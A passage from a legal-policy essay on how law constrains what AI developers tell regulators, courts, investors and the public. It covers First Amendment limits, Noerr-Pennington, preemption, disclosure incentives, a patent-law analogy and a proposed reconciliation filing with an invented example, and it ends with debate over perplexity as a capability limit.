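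The majority applied intermediate scrutiny to the emissions disclosures because it considered a company's own emissions to be facts that bear on investment decisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the majority objected that the risk reports would force companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to make value judgments on a politically contested subject, so it applied strict scrutiny to them.

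By this reasoning, California could probably make a developer publish how many times testers asked a model to carry out a cyberattack and how many times it succeeded. A requirement to estimate the chance of a catastrophe would be easier to challenge in court, especially since that chance depends partly on what criminals will do with the model. SB 53's required summaries of risk assessments fall between the two. California can argue that developers choose their own thresholds and only have to summarize assessments they have already done, so the state isn't making them adopt its views.

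The ruling was preliminary, and WilmerHale expected further review in *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The lower court must also decide whether the valid part of the emissions law can stand without the invalid part. If a court struck down SB 53's reporting duties, it would likewise have to decide whether the ban on false statements could stand without them.

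California had argued that its climate laws would prevent deception, and pointed to companies that present themselves as environmentally conscious while lobbying against climate legislation. The court answered that this is not inherently misleading. A developer may similarly advertise its commitment to safety and oppose a safety bill, as OpenAI did with SB 53. A company can sincerely believe that its own precautions are good and that a particular law is bad, even if people find this hypocritical.

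### What developers tell legislators and judges

The law may bar lawsuits even over false statements to a legislature. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, protects people who petition the government. In the first case, railroads hired a publicity firm to campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and disguised the campaign as the work of independent groups. The Court held that the truckers could not sue over the campaign under antitrust law, despite the deception. Courts later extended the protection to lawsuits and agency proceedings, and many apply it to claims outside antitrust law.

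Suppose a developer tells a Senate committee that its models cannot help anyone design a weapon, and the committee drops a bill. A competitor that had supported the bill would probably have no legal claim over that testimony, even if it was false.

The doctrine does not protect shams. A lawsuit is a sham if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it and the company brought it to hurt a competitor through the process itself. Deliberate falsehoods can also lose protection, depending on who receives them. In 1972, the Supreme Court observed that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" are not immune in adjudication, where officials decide a particular case on evidence. Lying to a patent examiner is therefore much riskier than lying to a legislator. Courts would have to decide how to treat a developer's voluntary submission to a federal testing body, because it is neither lobbying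 nor an application for a license.

*Noerr-Pennington* does not shield a developer from prosecution for lying to a federal agency. But the federal false-statements statute covers only some dealings with Congress, mainly administrative matters and formal investigations or reviews, so much ordinary lobbying is outside its scope.

States have a separate litigation privilege for court cases. California's version protects nearly anything a party, lawyer or witness communicates in connection with a lawsuit, even if the speaker knew it was false. Without the privilege, the loser of a case could prolong the dispute by suing the winner's witnesses. Prosecutors can still charge a witness with perjury, judges can punish lawyers for false filings, and someone who defeats a baseless case brought out of malice can sue for malicious prosecution.

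Both protections bar lawsuits over a statement but generally allow its use as evidence. In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court said that trial judges could admit evidence of lobbying to show a company's purpose. In 1986, California's supreme court allowed plaintiffs in one lawsuit to use statements made in another as evidence of the speakers' intent. So authors probably could not sue OpenAI for telling the Copyright Office that its models hold no copies of what they learn from, but they could quote the remark in a copyright case.

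### The federal effort to displace state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress to override it.

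The FTC responded with a July 2026 proposal, under which a developer that distorts a model's answers to obey a state law may be deceiving its customers. ICLE supports a uniform national policy but found this a weak basis for overriding state laws. Courts have never held that the FTC Act displaces state consumer law entirely, and ICLE knew of no state AI law that would prevent a company from also obeying the FTC Act. It also said judges are unlikely to give much weight to an agency's guidance on preemption.

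Even if the theory succeeded, it would hardly affect SB 53's ban on false statements or the matching ban in New York's RAISE Act. These bans govern what developers say about their models, not the models' outputs, and a developer can comply with both bans and the FTC Act by telling the truth. Neither the executive order nor the proposal has displaced either law.

Supporters of federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, reasonably object to the burden of complying with multiple sets of rules. Pao and colleagues note that California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents, which makes compliance harder. Each additional report gives a company another chance to contradict itself by accident. A few large states can also end up setting policy for the whole country.

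Opponents of preemption answer that Congress should write a replacement before anyone removes the state laws. In June, Sokhansanj and Arnold described a new bipartisan House bill that would have the FTC set transparency rules for training data, but those rules would not by themselves forbid developers to lie about dangerous capabilities. State enforcement also matters because the federal government buys AI models and decides who may export them, so it may not always want embarrassing facts to come out. A single national standard would make developers' statements easier to compare, but only if it kept a ban on such lies, like California's.

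### Does liability reward vagueness?

A careful developer that publishes details of its safety testing can take on more legal risk than one that offers only a vague assurance. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. One publishes the number of attacks it tested, the tools it used and an estimated success rate, while the other writes only that it takes safety extremely seriously. If both missed something, a lawyer can challenge specific claims in the first developer's report, but the second developer will argue that its statement was puffery.

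Pao and colleagues' advice to use plain, nontechnical language fits this pattern, and they note that courts often treat general talk of safety and responsible governance as puffery. ICLE warns that an overly broad approach to deception may lead AI companies to tell consumers less. But Pao and colleagues also advise companies to document the factual basis for each claim before making it. A company that follows both recommendations might publish fewer claims but have better evidence for them.

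How much less developers say depends on how much they could lose. Suppose a careful developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a specific safety claim will prove wrong and lead to a penalty. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million, the expected cost is $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer. If the claim might instead lead to a settlement as large as Apple's $250 million, the expected cost is $5 million, and the developer's lawyers may well delete the claim. Private lawsuits are therefore more likely than SB 53 to make developers cautious.

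Liability will also discourage some disclosures more than others. A developer that stopped publishing benchmark scores would lose sales because buyers want them, but it loses little by leaving out the details of a failed safeguard test, which few buyers demand. Developers are therefore most likely to stop volunteering information about danger, and outsiders have the fewest other ways to get that information.

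Research on securities lawsuits is mixed but gives some support to the objection. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) studied more than 800 companies that investors had sued over their disclosures and found that the companies gave investors less information afterward. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies issued more earnings forecasts after they were covered by state laws that made one type of shareholder suit harder to bring.

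Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. Companies issued fewer forecasts when legal changes made investor lawsuits less likely, and more when lawsuits became more likely. The effect appeared mainly among companies with bad news, which may have warned investors early to avoid being sued for hiding it. The studies may differ because they examined different kinds of lawsuit. All three concern financial information, which investors constantly press companies for, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI developer would do with an alarming test result.

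One reply to the objection is to protect honest mistakes, as SB 53 does for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Congress went further in 1998, fearing that companies would not share what they knew about whether their computers would fail in the year 2000. It generally limited liability for false statements on the subject to companies that had lied or been reckless, and in most cases it barred plaintiffs from using a company's readiness disclosures as proof that their contents were true. SB 53's exception applies only to its own ban on false statements. If a developer candidly describes a model's weakness in its system card, a plaintiff in an injury case can still quote the passage against it.

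Another reply is to punish omissions as well as false statements, so that developers can't avoid liability by saying nothing. The law on half-truths already does this once a developer has chosen to speak, and the European Union can fine a provider for an incomplete answer to an official request. A general duty to reveal everything important would lead to too much disclosure. In a 1976 case about what companies must tell shareholders, the Supreme Court worried that fear of liability would lead companies to bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, which suggests that the worry was reasonable.

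Mandatory disclosure is the most direct way to keep developers from saying less, since they can't stay silent about something they must publish. It may also change what companies do. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit credited studies finding that companies cut their emissions by about 7% to 8% when they had to report them, according to WilmerHale. But a company can fill a required document with vague language, as the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers showed. Companies have less room to be vague about the number of attempts, the tools and the results, which are also the kind of facts the Ninth Circuit seems most willing to let a state demand. A developer that has to publish every test could still run fewer of them, unless the law also requires specific tests.

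## Rules that would require one reconciled account

Even if developers had to publish more test results, nothing would make them compare what they tell different audiences. Estoppel, admissions and fraud suits mostly help after somebody else has found a contradiction, and regulatory estoppel only stops a company from taking advantage of the contradiction in a later lawsuit. US patent law applies earlier, while a company is seeking a patent. The company should not tell the patent office anything that conflicts with what it told another agency, and it must promptly correct the record if it discovers a conflict.

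### Belcher v. Hospira

In 2012, Belcher Pharmaceuticals asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve its version of an epinephrine (adrenaline) injection. In solution, the drug gradually turns into a weaker mirror-image form, at a rate that depends on the solution's acidity. Belcher told the agency that a pH range of 2.8 to 3.3, which a Swiss manufacturer had already used, was the "old" one, and that moving to a lower range was "a very minor change". When the FDA asked for more data on the lower range, Belcher went back to the old one, partly to win approval sooner.

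Belcher applied for a patent in 2014. When the examiner rejected the application as obvious, the company's lawyer replied that the same range of 2.8 to 3.3 "was unexpectedly found to be critical" to keeping the drug potent. The examiner accepted this and allowed the patent. Belcher later sued a competitor, Hospira, for infringing it.

Darren Rubin, Belcher's chief science officer, had worked on both applications. He knew that the company had called the range old. He also knew of a rival's product already on the market. Belcher had three batches of it tested, and all fell within the range. Rubin did not tell the patent office any of this.

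In *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc.* (2021), the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that Belcher could not enforce its patent because of "inequitable conduct". Hospira had to prove that the patent office would have refused the patent had it known what Rubin withheld. It also had to meet the demanding standard of proving that intent to deceive was the single most reasonable inference from the evidence.

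Belcher lost because it withheld the earlier product, not simply because its two accounts differed. Its statements to the FDA helped show that Rubin had withheld the product deliberately. His knowledge was also unusually easy to prove because he had handled both applications himself.

### The patent office's 2022 notice

Eight days after the decision, Senators Patrick Leahy and Thom Tillis asked the patent office to reduce "inappropriate conflicting statements" to federal agencies, according to Cooley's *Inconsistent Positions at FDA and USPTO Render Patent Unenforceable* (2021). They worried that a drug company could tell the FDA its product was the same as an old one, then tell the patent office it was new.

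The USPTO responded in July 2022 with *Duties of Disclosure and Reasonable Inquiry During Examination, Reexamination, and Reissue*, telling applicants to make sure that their statements to different agencies about the claimed invention are consistent. Anyone who files a paper with the office certifies, after an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, that its factual claims have evidentiary support. That inquiry may include reading what the company sent to the FDA. Examiners can demand such documents themselves, and even marketing material can count if it bears on whether the invention qualifies for a patent.

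The notice also warns companies against "walling off" their patent lawyers from the lawyers seeking FDA approval so that neither group learns what the other knows. Penalties range from striking a paper to ending the proceeding. The USPTO also cites the example of a practitioner it suspended for four years for not correcting a declaration after learning it was inaccurate.

Patent lawyers disagreed about how much of this was new. Katzenellenbogen and Stewart (2022), in *What USPTO's Disclosure Duties Notice Says And Doesn't Say*, expected a dispute over whether the notice merely clarified existing law, especially on the duty to investigate. Chun (2022), in *Get Your Story Straight*, thought it went far beyond requiring candor. The notice's wording is more modest than Chun's reading suggests, since a duty to investigate arises only when the circumstances call for it. But a lawyer who misjudges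 the circumstances risks sanctions, so it is safest to read everything.

It is hard to tell whether the notice has reduced contradictions. The law firm Goodwin (2022) pointed out that companies' submissions to the FDA are often confidential, so a patent examiner may not learn of a conflict unless the applicant reveals it.

### A reconciliation filing for AI developers

Lawmakers could adapt these rules to AI. The scheme below illustrates how, using the patent rules and existing AI statutes. It is not a published proposal.

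Each large frontier developer, as California defines the term, would file a reconciliation statement when it releases a model. The statement would list the material claims the developer had made about the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards to customers, investors, courts, regulators and the public over the past year. For each claim, it would give the model version, safeguards and tools, task, test conditions, threshold for success, and date. Where two claims seemed to conflict, the developer would explain the difference or correct one of them.

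The list should leave out policy opinions and defenses the developer has pleaded only in the alternative, since neither commits the developer to a fact about its model. It should include models the developer uses only internally, which it could perhaps report in a confidential quarterly filing.

A senior officer would have to sign the statement and certify that it rested on a reasonable inquiry. This would put one person in Rubin's position of knowing what the company had told everyone. In the Cruise litigation, investors could not show that General Motors' chief executive was in that position.

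Since 2002, American law has required public companies' chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their financial reports in a similar way. The weakness is that signing can become a formality. An officer at an AI developer who does not understand the tests will ask subordinates to certify their own parts, then sign relying on their assurances. The officer may also press colleagues to make vaguer claims, which are easier to reconcile.

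The developer would also have to correct a claim within perhaps 15 days of learning that it was wrong or out of date, and send the correction, as far as practical, to everyone who had received the original. Once researchers extracted most of a novel from a commercial model, this duty would have required OpenAI and Google to revisit what they had told the Copyright Office about copies of training data.

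The last part is information-sharing, without which each agency could check the filing only against its own records. Agencies can start sharing without a new law. MoFo's *Recent Biden Administration Efforts on Drug Pricing* (2022) traces the patent notice partly to a 2021 executive order on competition. After that order, the acting head of the FDA wrote to the acting head of the patent office. For AI, California's emergency office, New York's Department of Financial Services, the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal model testers might each hold part of the record.

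However, sharing could discourage developers from taking part in voluntary programs. A developer that lets federal officials test a model before release may stop if it expects the results to reach securities investigators. As a compromise, agencies could share an index of the claims they have received and request the underlying documents only when two entries conflict.

The patent office can refuse a patent, but American AI developers need no approval to release a model, so the scheme would need its own penalty. One option is to deny SB 53's good-faith exception to a developer that left a conflicting claim off its list. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules under the RAISE Act and might try to use it to require the filing, but a developer would probably challenge its authority.

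### A sample entry

In this invented entry, a developer called Halden describes how well its model H-1 can exploit software flaws that nobody has reported. Halden files the entry on May 22.

| Audience and date | What Halden said | What the claim covered | Explanation in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, March 1 | "H-1 finds security flaws that human reviewers miss" | Finding flaws in a customer's own code, safeguards on | No conflict. Finding a flaw is a different task from exploiting it. |
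| Federal testers, in confidence, March 8 | H-1 wrote a working attack in 6 of 200 attempts | Safeguards off, standard tools | Out of date. With better tools, H-1 succeeded in 46 of 200 attempts in May. Halden sent the testers the new figure on May 20. |
| The public, in the system card, March 15 | "H-1 produced no working attacks in 200 attempts" | Safeguards on, standard tools | True but incomplete. Halden has added that H-1 sometimes succeeds with its safeguards off. |
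| Investors, May 12 | "H-1 already does the work of an expert attacker" | Safeguards off, better tools | Unsupported, because H-1 failed 154 of 200 attempts. Halden has withdrawn the claim. |

Halden's figure of 3% was accurate in March, so the company had not lied to the testers. By May, however, the true success rate was 23%. Nobody outside Halden could have discovered that the figure was outdated, because the testers' results were confidential and the later test was internal. If Halden had not had a duty to correct the figure, the testers might have kept relying on it.

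The entry depends on Halden listing its claims honestly. A company willing to hide the May test from the testers would presumably leave it out of the filing too. But the officer who signed the filing would then have made a false statement to the government, which is easier to prosecute than saying nothing.

### Costs, trade secrets and dangerous details

Preparing the filing would cost a company the size of OpenAI little compared with training a model. Delay is a bigger concern, since lawyers would have to track down what sales staff and executives had said on several continents. Restricting the filing to material claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards would keep it manageable. Exempting smaller developers would spare start-ups the work, but some of them may have dangerous models, and a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

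The trade-secret objection is stronger for some facts than for others. A rival can learn from a success rate how good a model is, but it can usually learn that from the developer's advertising already. The tools and prompts that raised Halden's rate from 3% to 23% are more valuable, and also more dangerous to publish because a criminal could copy them. Halden could put them in a confidential annex and publish only the claims, the number of attempts and the explanations.

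Publishing even the bare numbers could help an attacker choose which model to steal or jailbreak, but a developer that advertises its model as the best in the world at hacking has already given attackers much the same information. The greater risk is that the developer would use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts, so an outside auditor should confirm that the public version of the account is not more reassuring than the full one.

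### Whether a shared measure would help

Claims would be easier to reconcile if every developer measured capability the same way. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they showed competitors more clearly where the company stands.

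Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words, from text it has not seen before, and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss.

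Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted AI companies to agree on capability limits and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

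Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing limits on it. Loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code, and a limit on loss would push them to rely more on this later stage.

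OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A developer could report the same perplexity for both models to every audience and still leave everyone badly misinformed about the stronger one.

The gap probably extends beyond OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of these downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' closed models.

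Companies are also hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a change of tokenizer might have distorted the comparison among OpenAI's own models. Scoring every model per character on the same text would remove part of the problem, but a developer could train on similar text to improve its score.

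A developer facing a limit would have the opposite incentive, to make its score look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observed that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in ten billion. Its perplexity would rise by about a quarter, but it might still program or hack just as well.

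Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity limits could be useful alongside other measures. They also report that Pachocki himself listed among the measure's problems that it is detached from "actionable evaluations". This may be the most serious problem for holding developers to their claims, because perplexity does not show whether a model can break into a network or whether its safeguards work.

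Perplexity could still help identify which model a claim is about. When Google said that its improved Deep Think mode ran on an existing model, outsiders could not check. Different base-model scores on the same test would have cast doubt on Google's claim, although matching scores would not have confirmed it. A sharp improvement in perplexity could also trigger new tests for dangerous capabilities. A standard way of reporting test conditions would help developers more with the claims themselves than a single number would.

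### What companies can do already

Companies can do much of this without a new law. Pao and colleagues recommend that the teams responsible for AI compliance, securities disclosure and communications jointly review statements about AI. The reviewers should keep the legal tests separate, because a fact that matters little to investors may still require a report to a safety regulator.

They also recommend a "vocabulary map" and a common way of classifying incidents, so that each term means the same thing in public, investor and regulatory documents. OpenAI's entry for "critical" would distinguish the capability level in its own framework from New York's category of safety incidents.

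Pao and colleagues want companies to prepare a factual record in advance. For a claim about hacking, that record would need to include the test results and the test conditions. If Halden had followed this advice, someone would have had to look for evidence supporting "the work of an expert attacker" and would have found 154 failures before the executive used the phrase with investors.

These steps are meant to protect the company, but the records can also be used against it. If the executive had seen the 154 failures and made the claim anyway, the records would be strong evidence of scienter. Some companies will therefore have lawyers run the review and try to keep the results privileged, which would leave regulators with consistent statements but no way to see the results behind them.
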